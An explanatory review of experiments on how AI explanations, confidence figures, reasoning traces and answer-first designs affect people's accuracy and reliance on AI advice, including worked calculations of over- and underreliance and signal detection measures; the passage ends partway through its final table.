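# AI explanations and cognitive forcing: how they affect users' accuracy, reliance and reasoning

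## How experiments on AI advice work and what they measure

AI systems often advise people who make the final decision. A judge deciding on bail may see a program's estimate of how likely the defendant is to reoffend, and a doctor may see a program's suggested diagnosis. The person is there partly to catch the program's mistakes, but people miss many of them. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) describes people following wrong suggestions even when they would have chosen better on their own.

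Researchers have tried two broad remedies, explanations and cognitive forcing. With an explanation, the system shows a reason along with its advice, and the person can reject advice whose reason looks bad. Cognitive forcing adds a step that makes quick acceptance harder, such as asking for the person's own answer before the advice appears. Whether either remedy looks successful depends a good deal on what researchers measure.

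### One trial, step by step

*Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveyed more than 80 papers on studies of AI-assisted decisions with human participants. The tasks included diagnosing disease, approving loans and choosing medicine for fictional aliens, but most of the experiments have the same basic design.

In one common task, participants guess from short profiles whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. For each profile, a participant reads a few facts (age, schooling, occupation, hours worked) and sees the AI's advice, for example "over $50,000". There may also be an explanation, such as a row of bars showing how far each fact pushed the AI's estimate up or down. The participant then chooses an answer and is free to ignore the advice and explanation. At the end, the researchers compare the final answers with the true ones, which they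 already know.

The AI's advice has to be wrong some of the time so that users have errors to catch, and researchers control how often. Some use a real model and select items that give it the error rate they want. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, did this to bring the AI's accuracy close to that of an average person, because an AI far better than its user leaves the user little to add. Others simulate the AI, a method called "Wizard of Oz". Buçinca and colleagues built a simulated adviser that was right 75% of the time. Simulation gives researchers full control over the number and kind of errors, but Lai and colleagues warn that errors resembling a real model's are hard to invent.

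Most participants are not experts. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured how well people's reliance matched the quality of the advice. Twenty of the studies used novices, mostly crowd workers, who do small paid jobs online. Tasks also differ in whether a careful person could spot an error. Participants can check whether an article is about sport by rereading it, but rereading a person's profile won't reveal their income, so participants who doubt the AI's answer have only a hunch to go on.

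### Overreliance, underreliance and complementary performance

Suppose a participant judges 20 profiles, and the AI is right on 15 of them, or 75%. Working alone, the participant would get 14 right, or 70%. With the AI's advice, the participant is right on 13 of the 15 profiles where the AI is right and 3 of the 5 where it is wrong, for a total of 16, or 80%.

The participant followed the AI's advice on two of the five profiles where it was wrong, which is overreliance. They also showed underreliance by rejecting right advice on two of the other fifteen profiles and keeping their own wrong answer. Their final accuracy was 80%, higher than the AI's 75% and the 70% they scored alone. Bansal and colleagues call this complementary performance, meaning that the person and the AI together do better than either alone. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) uses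 "complementarity" for a looser standard, doing better than the AI alone.

In a two-option task, a person who always follows the AI's advice gets the same score as the AI. Each rejection of wrong advice adds a point to that score, and each rejection of right advice subtracts one. The participant in the example rejected three pieces of wrong advice and two of right advice, and so scored 16 to the AI's 15. A person who rejects right advice more often than wrong advice would score higher by accepting all of it.

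### Why overall accuracy can hide a difference

Overall accuracy is a weighted average of two separate accuracies. If p is the AI's accuracy, then

accuracy = p × (accuracy when the advice is right) + (1 − p) × (accuracy when the advice is wrong)

For the participant above, this is 0.75 × 13/15 + 0.25 × 3/5 = 0.65 + 0.15 = 0.80. Now imagine the same 20 profiles under another design, call it design B, where the participant accepts nearly everything:

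| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers when the advice is right | 13 of 15 (87%) | 15 of 15 (100%) |
| Right answers when the advice is wrong | 3 of 5 (60%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| Overall accuracy | 16 of 20 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Advice followed | 15 of 20 (75%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |

Overall accuracy is the same under both designs, but the participant catches three of the AI's five errors under design A and only one under design B. An experimenter who reported only overall accuracy would conclude that the choice of design made no difference.

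With these weights, when p is 0.75, a design that lowers people's accuracy on right advice by one percentage point has to raise their accuracy on wrong advice by three points to keep overall accuracy the same. In general the ratio is p/(1 − p), so it is nine to one for an AI that is right 90% of the time. A design can therefore help people reject bad advice, as intended, and still leave overall accuracy unchanged because it also makes them a little too suspicious of good advice.

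For the same reason, which design scores higher can depend on the AI's accuracy, p, which the experimenter often chooses. If people kept the accuracies in the table while p rose to 90%, design A would score 84% and design B 92%. If p were 50%, A would score 73% and B 60%. These figures only illustrate the arithmetic, since real people would probably adjust to a better or worse adviser.

The share of AI advice that people follow doesn't show how well they tell right advice from wrong. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. Their accuracy is 100% if all the advice they reject is wrong, and 33.3% if all of it is right.

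These participants differ in discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong. In the table, the participant under design A follows 87% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice. Under design B the figures are 100% and 80%, a much smaller gap. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* that team accuracy can rise because people discriminate better or because they accept correct advice more often, and the accuracy figure alone cannot show which. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) build a formal measure on the same distinction in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*.

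### Advice at once, or own answer first

In a one-stage trial, the person sees the question and the advice together and answers once. In a two-stage trial, the person answers alone, then sees the advice and may revise. Researchers can see directly whether the advice changed the answer only in a two-stage trial, because only that design records the person's initial answer.

Suppose that the results under design A came from two-stage trials, and that the participant's first answers were right on 10 of the 15 profiles with right advice and 4 of the 5 with wrong advice. On nine profiles the first answer and the advice disagreed, and each disagreement ended in one of four ways:

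| First answer | Advice | What the person does | Profiles | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Changes to the advice | 3 | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the first answer | 2 | Underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the first answer | 3 | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Changes to the advice | 1 | Overreliance |

On the other 11 profiles, the participant's first answer already matched the advice, and on one of these both were wrong. The final answer there agrees with bad advice, but the participant may have given the advice no weight. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) argues that reliance cannot be inferred when the first answer and the advice match, and *Adjust for Trust* (2025) calculates its rates only over disagreements, where the two differ. Over disagreements, the overreliance rate in the example is 1 in 4 (25%), compared with 2 in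 5 (40%) over all wrong advice. The underreliance rate instead rises, from 2 in 15 (13%) over all right advice to 2 in 5 (40%) over disagreements. Both approaches are widely used. Raees and Papangelis classify 10 of their 22 studies as looking only at the advice and the final answer, and another 10 as looking at what happened to a first answer that differed from the advice. Overreliance rates from two papers may therefore have different denominators, which makes them hard to compare directly.

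Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people in two-stage trials may anchor on their first answer, and that many real decisions include no separate unaided judgment before the AI gives advice. Still, 20 of the 22 studies in the 2026 review used a two-stage procedure, while four used a one-stage procedure (some used both). Asking for an answer first is also one of the forcing designs under test, so a two-stage experiment that compares advice with and without explanations puts every participant through a forcing step. Its result may not apply to a screen that shows everything at once.

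### Explanations

Most explanations in these experiments cover a single piece of advice. The most common kind identifies the parts of the input that mattered most. In text, these are usually shown as highlighted words; for a profile, they might be shown as bars, as in the income example. Some models directly provide weights for how much each part mattered. For others, researchers use a separate method such as LIME, which alters parts of the input, measures how the model's output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. Explanations produced this way approximate what the model did, and the approximation may be poor.

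Lai and colleagues describe several other kinds of explanation. An example-based explanation shows similar past cases with their true outcomes, which here might be three people with the same occupation and their incomes. A rule-based explanation gives a rule such as "if the person has a degree and works more than 45 hours, then over $50,000". A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the advice. Written explanations give reasons for an answer in ordinary language. Bansal and colleagues used them for law-school admission questions, where highlighting words could not easily show a logical contradiction. Many interfaces also display a confidence figure, which is the system's estimate of how likely its advice is to be right, but this gives no reason for the advice.

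A simple explanation design shows the advice and its explanation together, with no extra step. An explanation-only design gives the person relevant information without a recommended answer, so they have to reach their own conclusion.

### Forcing functions and fast thinking

A cognitive forcing function is a step added at the moment of decision to interrupt quick judgment and prompt analysis. The idea comes from medicine, where examples include checklists and diagnostic time-outs. Buçinca and colleagues describe three versions for AI advice. In the answer-first design, the person commits to an answer before seeing the advice and may then revise it. The second version delays the advice, in the hope that people will form their own view while they wait. The third hides the advice until the person asks for it. All three can include the same explanation as a simple explanation design, so an experiment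 can keep the content fixed and vary only the procedure.

The reasoning behind them draws on dual-process theory from psychology, which divides thinking into two types. System 1 is fast and automatic and relies on rules of thumb. System 2 is slow, deliberate and tiring, and people use it sparingly. System 1 works well for most daily decisions, and an expert's quick recognition of a familiar pattern is often sound, but System 1 also produces predictable errors.

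Explanations were supposed to help because people would study each one and notice when the reasoning failed. This takes deliberate (System 2) thinking on every item. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people skip it and form a general impression of how competent the AI is. An explanation may then raise trust just by being present. If this is right, a better explanation will not help much unless something also gets people to read it critically, which is what forcing functions are meant to do. How much prompting someone needs may depend on Need for Cognition, a personality trait defined by how much a person enjoys effortful thinking.

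### Decisions, ratings and reasoning

Researchers measure three families of outcome, and a design can do well on one and badly on another.

Decision outcomes include overall accuracy, accuracy when the AI's advice is right and when it is wrong, overreliance, underreliance, and often the time taken. Rejecting wrong advice guarantees a correct answer only when there are two options. With more options, a person can reject the AI's wrong answer and choose a different wrong one, so less overreliance does not always mean an equal gain in accuracy.

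After a block of questions, participants might rate their experience by scoring a statement such as "I would like to use this system frequently" from 1 to 5. Other items cover trust, difficulty or how complex the system seemed. Trust is an attitude and doesn't always match reliance, which is what a person does. Lai and colleagues note that workload, time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect whether people follow advice. A hurried user, for example, may follow a system they distrust. Ratings of understanding have a similar weakness, since people can feel that they understand a model without being able to predict what it will do.

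Reasoning outcomes concern how a person thought or what they took away, such as whether they learned to do the task better without help, what they remember, and what arguments they can give. Researchers can infer little about these outcomes from a correct final answer, because someone who copies correct advice 20 times gets a perfect score and may have learned nothing. Measuring them takes extra work, such as a later test with the AI switched off. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies, of which 16 measured accuracy and 20 collected user ratings of some kind. They found that studies rarely measure whether people lose skill at a task by relying on the AI.

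## Explanations raise acceptance of both right and wrong advice

Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 crowd workers to test whether explanations help people judge an AI's advice. People who saw explanations were generally more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. Explanations that helped them judge the advice should have made them accept wrong answers less often. Their accuracy rose when the AI was right and fell when it was wrong, so overall they were about as accurate as people who saw only the advice and a confidence figure.

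The AI in these experiments was a text classifier from around 2020, far weaker than current language models. The contrary evidence below also comes from older, single-purpose systems.

### Why a very accurate AI hides the problem

Earlier experiments had seemed to show that explanations help. Bansal and colleagues reviewed seven of them, on tasks including predicting house prices and anticipating low blood oxygen during surgery. In all seven, the AI alone would have done better than the person and the AI together. In a study of fake hotel reviews by Vivian Lai and colleagues, for instance, people were right 51.1% of the time on their own, which is close to guessing, and 74.6% of the time with the AI's help. The AI alone was right 87.0% of the time.

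When the AI is much more accurate than people, they score higher by agreeing with it more often, even if the explanation doesn't help them tell which of its answers are wrong. If a person accepted the AI's answer on an extra tenth of the items, chosen at random, their accuracy on the hotel reviews would rise by about 3.6 percentage points, a tenth of the gap between 51.1% for people alone and 87.0% for the AI. The gain would be only 0.2 points if the person scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. An explanation that only persuaded people to agree would therefore look like a success on the hotel reviews but make almost no difference when the two scores are that close.

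People are also less likely to catch an error by an AI that is much better at the task than they are, because they would probably get the same item wrong.

### Three tasks with an evenly matched AI

Bansal and colleagues therefore matched the AI's accuracy to an average person's on three tasks. In two of them, one with beer reviews and one with book reviews, participants judged whether each of 50 reviews was mostly positive or mostly negative. The third task used 20 logical reasoning questions, each with four possible answers, from a preparation book for the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), the American entrance exam for law schools.

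In pilot studies, people working alone scored 87% on the beer reviews, 85% on the book reviews and 67% on the law questions. The researchers picked reviews on which the AI was right 84% of the time (42 of 50) and law questions on which it was right 65% of the time (13 of 20).

The pay gave people a reason to try to be more accurate than the AI. Each right answer on a review earned 5 cents, with a bonus of 50 cents for a score above 90% or a dollar for a score above 95%. Someone who always followed the AI's advice would earn $2.10 and no bonus, while someone with 48 right answers would earn $3.40 in total. On the law questions, always following the AI earned a $2 bonus, but the top bonus of $3 required a score of 85%, which the AI's advice alone didn't reach.

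One group in each task worked alone. The others saw the AI's advice and its confidence together with the question, in one of these forms:

- advice and confidence only
- an explanation of the top answer, which on the reviews meant highlighting the words that counted most towards it
- an explanation of the top two answers, with a second colour for words that pointed the other way
- an adaptive explanation, which covered the top two answers when the AI's confidence was below a threshold and only the top answer otherwise

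The adaptive version reflected the idea that a good assistant argues both sides when it is unsure. About 100 people took part in each condition.

The researchers also varied where the explanations came from. For the reviews, most came from the LIME method, but one group saw adaptive explanations, for which a researcher had picked a short, convincing phrase for each side. People wrote all the explanations for the law questions because no automatic method could explain them well enough. The preparation book supplied reasons for the right answers, and the researchers wrote similar arguments for the wrong ones. So when the AI chose a wrong answer to a law question, participants read an argument for it that was written to sound plausible.

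### Gains and losses that cancel out

On the beer reviews, people working alone scored 82%. When they saw the AI's advice and its confidence, they scored 89%, better than either the person or the AI alone. When the AI also explained its top answer, they scored 88%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

On the other two tasks, advice with a confidence figure raised accuracy in relative terms by 2.2% for the book reviews and 20.1% for the law questions. People with the AI's help were more accurate than both the AI and unaided people on every task, but no form of explanation raised accuracy significantly more than the confidence figure did.

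On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's top answer made people more accurate when the advice was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Because right advice was much more common, a small gain in accuracy on right advice could offset a larger loss on wrong advice. For example, if explanations led someone to accept one more of the 42 right pieces of advice and one more of the 8 wrong ones, their accuracy would rise by 2.4 points on right advice and fall by 12.5 points on wrong advice, but their total score wouldn't change.

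The same pattern had appeared in a pilot study of 150 people that used a simpler classifier. However, the results for wrong advice come from only eight reviews in each set and seven law questions. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* later re-analysed the data with its own measure.

Explaining the top two answers seemed to make people a little more suspicious of the AI's errors, but it also made them somewhat less accurate when the AI was right. Adaptive explanations were meant to combine the benefits of explaining only the top answer and explaining the top two. They made people agree with the AI less often when its confidence was low, but final accuracy did not rise significantly.

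Bansal and colleagues suggest two reasons. People who doubt the AI still have to find the right answer themselves, and a low-confidence warning can't help with errors that the AI makes with high confidence. The first was probably the bigger obstacle on the reviews, because only one of the AI's eight errors in each set came with confidence above the threshold. The confidence figure was already a good guide, since the advice was right on 24 of 25 reviews above the threshold and 18 of 25 below it. To help, an explanation had to add something to what users could learn from that figure.

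Better explanations didn't solve the problem either. On the reviews, participants were about as accurate with phrases picked by a person as with LIME's highlights. But they seemed to like the hand-picked phrases. On the beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw them found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those shown only its confidence figure.

Book reviews were the exception, with explanations of the top answer raising accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues think this may be because most people could spot those errors unaided, and so learned to rely on the AI less. Consistent with this, about 30% of participants on the book reviews said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% on the beer reviews and 11% on the law questions. But people who saw only confidence figures met the same errors, so this doesn't fully explain why those who saw explanations did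 better. The highlights may have made the errors more obvious, but the experiment wasn't designed to test that.

Studies of newer systems report similar findings. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found no measurable difference in how written explanations affected people's acceptance of right and wrong advice. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations from language models increased reliance but not average accuracy.

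### Factory workers and radiologists

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) provides the best opposing evidence, from two experiments in which experienced professionals did tasks close to their own jobs.

In the first experiment, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspected 200 photographs of circuit boards, 28 of which showed a defect. Each worker had a picture of a faultless board for comparison and a quality score from the AI between 0 and 100, with scores below 90 suggesting a defect. Some randomly chosen workers also saw a heatmap that coloured the area where the AI had detected a possible fault. In the second experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, with the same kinds of score and heatmap. Seven of the X-rays showed lesions.

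The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of a person's accuracy on the normal items and their accuracy on the defective or diseased ones. Averaging the two keeps the many normal items from outweighing the few abnormal ones. Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3% among the factory workers and from 79.1% to 83.8% among the radiologists, and neither group took longer to decide.

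The two groups improved in different ways:

| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, score only | 93.5% | 13.6% |
| Factory workers, score and heatmap | 98.6% | 3.1% |
| Radiologists, score only | 72.4% | 42.3% |
| Radiologists, score and heatmap | 82.1% | 49.2% |

With heatmaps, factory workers followed more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice. Radiologists followed more of both, much like the crowd workers judging beer reviews. Senoner and colleagues attribute the improvement to experts following right advice more and overruling wrong advice more, but only the factory workers overruled wrong advice more.

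Heatmaps made the radiologists more accurate overall because most of the advice was right. The AI's reported scores imply that it made only five errors in each experiment, missing two abnormal items and raising three false alarms. At the rates in the table, a radiologist with heatmaps would get about 4.4 more X-rays right out of 50 by following more right advice, and lose about 0.3 by following more wrong advice. Even in the factory, most of the extra correct decisions came from accepting right advice, which added about ten boards out of 200, compared with about half a board from catching more of the AI's errors.

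Still, the fall from 13.6% to 3.1% in the factory does differ from the result on the beer reviews, though it rests on five boards. The workers' expertise probably isn't the main reason. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with crowd workers, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, nearly as much as the 7.7 points for the factory staff. And the radiologists, who averaged 13.5 years of experience, were the ones who followed more wrong advice.

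The task seems a better explanation. A worker who sees a coloured patch on a circuit board can compare that spot with the picture of the faultless board to see whether a part is missing. A radiologist has no such picture of the patient's lung, and may find it much harder to decide whether the faint shadow under a coloured patch is a lesion.

### How task, expertise and comparison change the result

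Heatmaps are a type of saliency map, an explanation that marks the parts of an image that mattered most to the AI's answer. In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, Müller (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps and found very mixed results. Of the 47 studies that compared the maps with no explanation, 26 reported a benefit, 14 a harm and 33 no effect. Many reported more than one of these results, for different conditions or measures. The counts don't measure the size of the effects, and only about half of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis.

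The results are easier to understand when the studies are grouped by task. In some, participants answered questions about the AI, such as what it would predict or whether it was relying on an irrelevant detail like a caption. Saliency maps usually helped them when the AI was wrong. In others, participants classified the image themselves, as in most experiments on AI advice, and Müller found benefits only when the AI was right. In a medical study by Sayres and colleagues, the maps improved diagnosis when a disease was present but led physicians to see disease in healthy images. The same kind of map could therefore help a developer find a model's faults but mislead a doctor using the model.

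Müller argues that a saliency map shows where the AI found its evidence but not how it interpreted that evidence. Such a map is useful when the main difficulty is knowing where to look. It is much less useful for guessing someone's age from a photograph, because everyone knows to look at the face and the hard part is estimating an age from the wrinkles. In one age-guessing experiment, people did just as well with distorted maps as with normal ones, which suggests that they got little information from either.

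The Siemens result fits this argument because finding a missing component on a crowded circuit board is a search problem. Lung lesions are also hard to find, and the radiologists' results match older research on visual search that Müller cites. Highlighting the right place helped people in those studies, but they did worse when the system was wrong. The factory result probably differs because workers could easily check the highlighted spot.

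The review gives little support to the idea that experts generally benefit more. Saliency maps usually did not help medical specialists classify images from their own field, and they did not improve experts' accuracy in identifying mines on sonar images. Few of the studies tested experts, however, and only one compared people with different levels of expertise in the subject.

The measured benefit of explanations also depends on what they are compared with. In the image classification studies, the few clear successes often came from comparing people who had saliency maps with random guessing, which is very easy to beat. Müller also cites an earlier review by Schemmer and colleagues that covered many kinds of explanation. It found that people did better with explained AI advice than when working unaided, but it found no benefit over AI advice without explanations. Bansal and colleagues used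 a tougher comparison, because their control group saw a confidence figure that was already a good guide to the AI's errors.

In the Siemens study, workers without heatmaps reached a balanced accuracy of 88.6%, while the AI alone reached 95.6%. These workers could therefore have improved a good deal just by agreeing with the AI more, as people could in the older experiments with very accurate AIs. A weak comparison doesn't explain the result, because workers without heatmaps also saw a graded score.

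### Examples and highlights

Different explanations can also have different effects on the same task. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024), 274 people, mostly psychology students and crowd workers, were asked to identify birds in 12 photographs, with a reference picture of each species. The AI was right on seven of the 12 (58%), roughly people's accuracy in pilot studies. The study used an answer-first design.

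One group saw the advice alone. A second also saw highlights on the parts of the photograph that mattered most to the AI's answer. A third saw the two pictures from the AI's training data that its model treated as most similar to the photograph. The fourth saw those pictures with highlights on them.

The table shows what people did when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right, and the other way round:

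| | Switched to right advice | Gave up a right answer when the advice was wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 41.1% | 11.2% | 66.9% |
| Highlights | 33.1% | 16.3% | 65.5% |
| Examples | 49.0% | 20.7% | 65.4% |
| Examples with highlights | 50.4% | 27.3% | 63.4% |

Examples made people more likely to change their answers, whether the AI's advice was right or wrong. The two groups shown examples, combined, switched to right advice significantly more often than the group shown highlights, and gave up right answers significantly more often than the group given advice alone. So explanations can increase overreliance even when people have already committed to their own answer.

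Highlights alone didn't have this effect. People who saw them switched to right advice less often than people who saw no explanation, although that difference could be due to chance. None of the explanations improved final accuracy. The analysis was exploratory, and the percentages are approximate because Casolin and colleagues assigned 50% to anyone who never faced the relevant situation.

In a second part of the study, participants tried to guess the AI's answer on four new photographs from the explanation alone. When the AI was wrong, people shown good examples guessed its answer correctly more often than people shown good highlights, by 33.6 percentage points. Examples counted as good when both showed the species the AI had named, so people could often tell its answer from the pictures. Casolin and colleagues point out that people could do this without knowing why the AI had chosen that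 species.

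## Explanations and reasoning traces from language models

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually explain their answers in ordinary prose. A heatmap shows only where an AI found its evidence, but a prose explanation also gives reasons, so a user can in principle find the step that fails. However, the prose is often just as fluent when the answer is wrong, and experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that persuasive explanations make people more likely to accept wrong answers as well as right ones. There is little evidence on whether these explanations also help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

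### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 American adults factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. They used 12 questions, each with two possible answers. In a pilot study, fewer than half of the people had answered each question correctly, which is worse than guessing.

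Each participant answered eight questions and saw one response to each from a fictional model called Theta, which was right half the time. A response could include a paragraph of explanation, links to three sources, both or neither. The researchers had generated the explanations in 2024 by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, whether or not it was. The links came from Perplexity, an AI search engine.

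The last column of the table averages people's accuracy on questions where Theta was right and questions where it was wrong:

| | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 percentage points and with wrong answers by 4.6 points. Bansal and colleagues had found much the same with a text classifier. People also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each response justified its answer. When responses included an explanation but no sources, right answers averaged 5.52 and wrong answers 5.51, so the explanations for wrong answers seemed just as good.

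Participants who saw only an answer agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right. Kim and colleagues attribute this to their choice of hard questions, on which the wrong answer tended to seem more plausible. Some of the agreement with wrong answers therefore reflects mistaken beliefs people already held, so the high rates in the table are a poor guide to overreliance on ordinary questions, and the differences between rows are more informative.

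Adding sources to the answer raised agreement with right answers by about 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10. The links were real and mostly led to accurate pages, which isn't always true of links from a language model. Most participants (189 of 308) never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't open any. Participants chose whether to open links, so some of that gap may exist because more careful people opened them.

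Adding an explanation to the sources raised agreement with wrong answers again, from 68.2% to 76.9%. Sources alone still gave the highest overall accuracy, but only because Theta was wrong so often. If agreement rates stayed the same, sources with an explanation would give higher accuracy once the AI was right more than about 57% of the time.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. The one about Brazil began with "yes" but then gave the country's population as about 213 million out of a total of 430 million, or roughly half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that came with a contradictory explanation, 83.3% of those with a consistent one, and about 73% of those with none. The contradictions seem to have cancelled the explanations' persuasive effect, but they left agreement only slightly lower than with no explanation. The comparison rests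 on only three questions, which may have differed from the other nine in other ways.

*LLM4Trust* (2026), a smaller study, found a much larger benefit. Its 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about trust evaluation with and without explanations from a language model, and the explanations raised their accuracy by about 29%. That overall figure doesn't show whether the explanations helped anyone catch an error.

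### Flawed reasoning and a confident tone

Many language models now generate a chain of thought, a series of written steps leading to an answer. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice when such a chain is faulty. They used a language model to generate a step-by-step argument about whether the behaviour in each of 400 moral scenarios was acceptable. Each scenario had a picture and a short text. After checking that the arguments were sound, they left some unchanged and put one kind of flaw into each of the others. The flaw was either the omission of a necessary step, a contradiction within the chain, or a hallucination, meaning a detail that was not in the picture or text.

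Each of 800 crowd workers read one chain and its verdict. They said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

| Flaw in the chain | Reported an error | Agreement with the verdict | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
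| Hallucination | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People caught about two-thirds of the contradictions and hallucinations but only 39.4% of the omissions, even though they were asked to consider whether there was an error. Omissions were probably harder to catch because readers had to work out for themselves that a step was missing, whereas a contradiction is visible in the text. Some participants may also have noticed a missing step but thought it too obvious to need stating, in which case the 39.4% understates how many noticed the omissions.

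Omissions also seem to be the most common flaw in practice. Park and colleagues used another language model to check unedited reasoning chains from six models that handle both images and text, and it flagged omissions in roughly 56% to 68% of them.

People who missed a flaw gave the verdict an average agreement rating of 4.08, close to the 4.21 for sound chains. Those who reported an error averaged 3.30. The experiment can't establish that people stop checking once they agree with a verdict, because spotting a flaw could equally have lowered their agreement, and participants answered the question about errors first.

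The researchers also varied the tone of the chains, using words such as "might" and "possibly" in hedged versions and phrases such as "without doubt" in confident ones. People reported errors in 50.4% of the hedged chains, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones, while agreement and trust barely changed. Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone makes people scrutinize the chains less.

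Those figures average about 46%, well below the 58% average for the three kinds of flawed chain, so they evidently include sound chains, where any reported error is a false alarm. A confident tone may instead have made people report fewer errors in both flawed and sound chains, without making them any worse at telling the two apart.

### Five ways to present an answer to an exam problem

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested what happens when people can't easily check the answer. The problems came from the JEE Advanced, a very hard entrance exam in mathematics, physics and chemistry for Indian engineering colleges. The participants had finished high school, so they knew the basics but would struggle to solve the problems.

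Each participant saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, a model that generates a long reasoning trace before it answers. Four answers were right and four were wrong. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the other four at random from a larger set. Participants judged whether each answer was correct, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment on top of a $3 fee.

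The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. Everyone saw the problem and the AI's answer, and four of the groups saw something more:

- **Answer only:** nothing else.
- **Reasoning trace:** the full text that R1 had generated on the way to its answer.
- **Summary:** a version of the trace in under 250 words, written by GPT-4o-mini. Commercial chatbots often show something similar in place of the full trace.
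- **One-sided explanation:** up to 250 words on why the answer was correct. A second model, DeepSeek V3, generated these after the fact, under the same instructions for right and wrong answers.
- **Two-sided explanation:** up to 250 words on why the answer might be correct and up to 250 on why it might not, also from DeepSeek V3.

People judged the AI's answer correctly 60.4% of the time with either the full trace or the two-sided explanation. The figure was 58.3% with the one-sided explanation, 56.2% with the summary and 53.8% with the answer alone. Guessing would have given 50%.

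The identical scores for the trace and the two-sided explanation conceal different behaviour. Palod and colleagues also give each group's recall, which here means the share of right answers that people accepted. Since exactly half the answers were right, this is enough to work out how many wrong answers they accepted. Call the accuracy A, the share of right answers accepted R and the share of wrong answers accepted W. The earlier formula for overall accuracy then becomes

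A = ½R + ½(1 − W), which gives W = 1 + R − 2A

People who saw the trace accepted 76.0% of the right answers and about 55% of the wrong ones (W = 1 + 0.760 − 1.208 = 0.552). Those who saw the two-sided explanation accepted 67.7% of the right answers and about 47% of the wrong ones. People therefore accepted more of both with the trace, and the gains and losses offset each other.

### Separating discrimination from readiness to accept

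Signal detection theory gives a way to measure these two things separately. It assumes that each answer leaves the reader with an impression, which can be placed on a scale, of how likely it is to be correct. Right answers tend to fall higher on the scale than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap. The reader sets a threshold and accepts every answer above it.

Lowering the threshold makes the reader accept more of both right and wrong answers, whereas better discrimination means that the two kinds make more distinct impressions. Discrimination is measured by d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), the distance between the average impressions of right and wrong answers, in units of the impressions' spread. Acceptance bias is measured by the criterion, c, which is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between those averages. A negative c means that the reader leans towards accepting.

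*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas, which assume that both sets of impressions follow bell curves of equal width. In terms of R and W they are

d′ = z(R) − z(W)

c = −½ [z(R) + z(W)]

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Someone who accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a d′ of 0, however trusting or suspicious they are. Someone with a d′ of 1 and no bias toward accepting or rejecting answers would accept about 69% of right answers and 31% of wrong ones.

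For the group with the reasoning trace, z(0.760) is 0.71 and z(0.552) is 0.13, so d′ is about 0.58 and c about −0.42. The same calculation for every condition gives:

| | Accuracy | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.8% | 60.9% | 53% | 0.19 | −0.18 |
| Summary | 56.2% | 64.6% | 52% | 0.32 | −0.21 |
| One-sided explanation | 58.3% | 75.0% | 58% | 0.46 | −0.44 |
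| Two-sided explanation | 60.4% | 67.7% | 47% | 0.54 | −0.19 |
| Reasoning trace | 60.4% | 76.0% | 55% | 0.58 | −0.42 |

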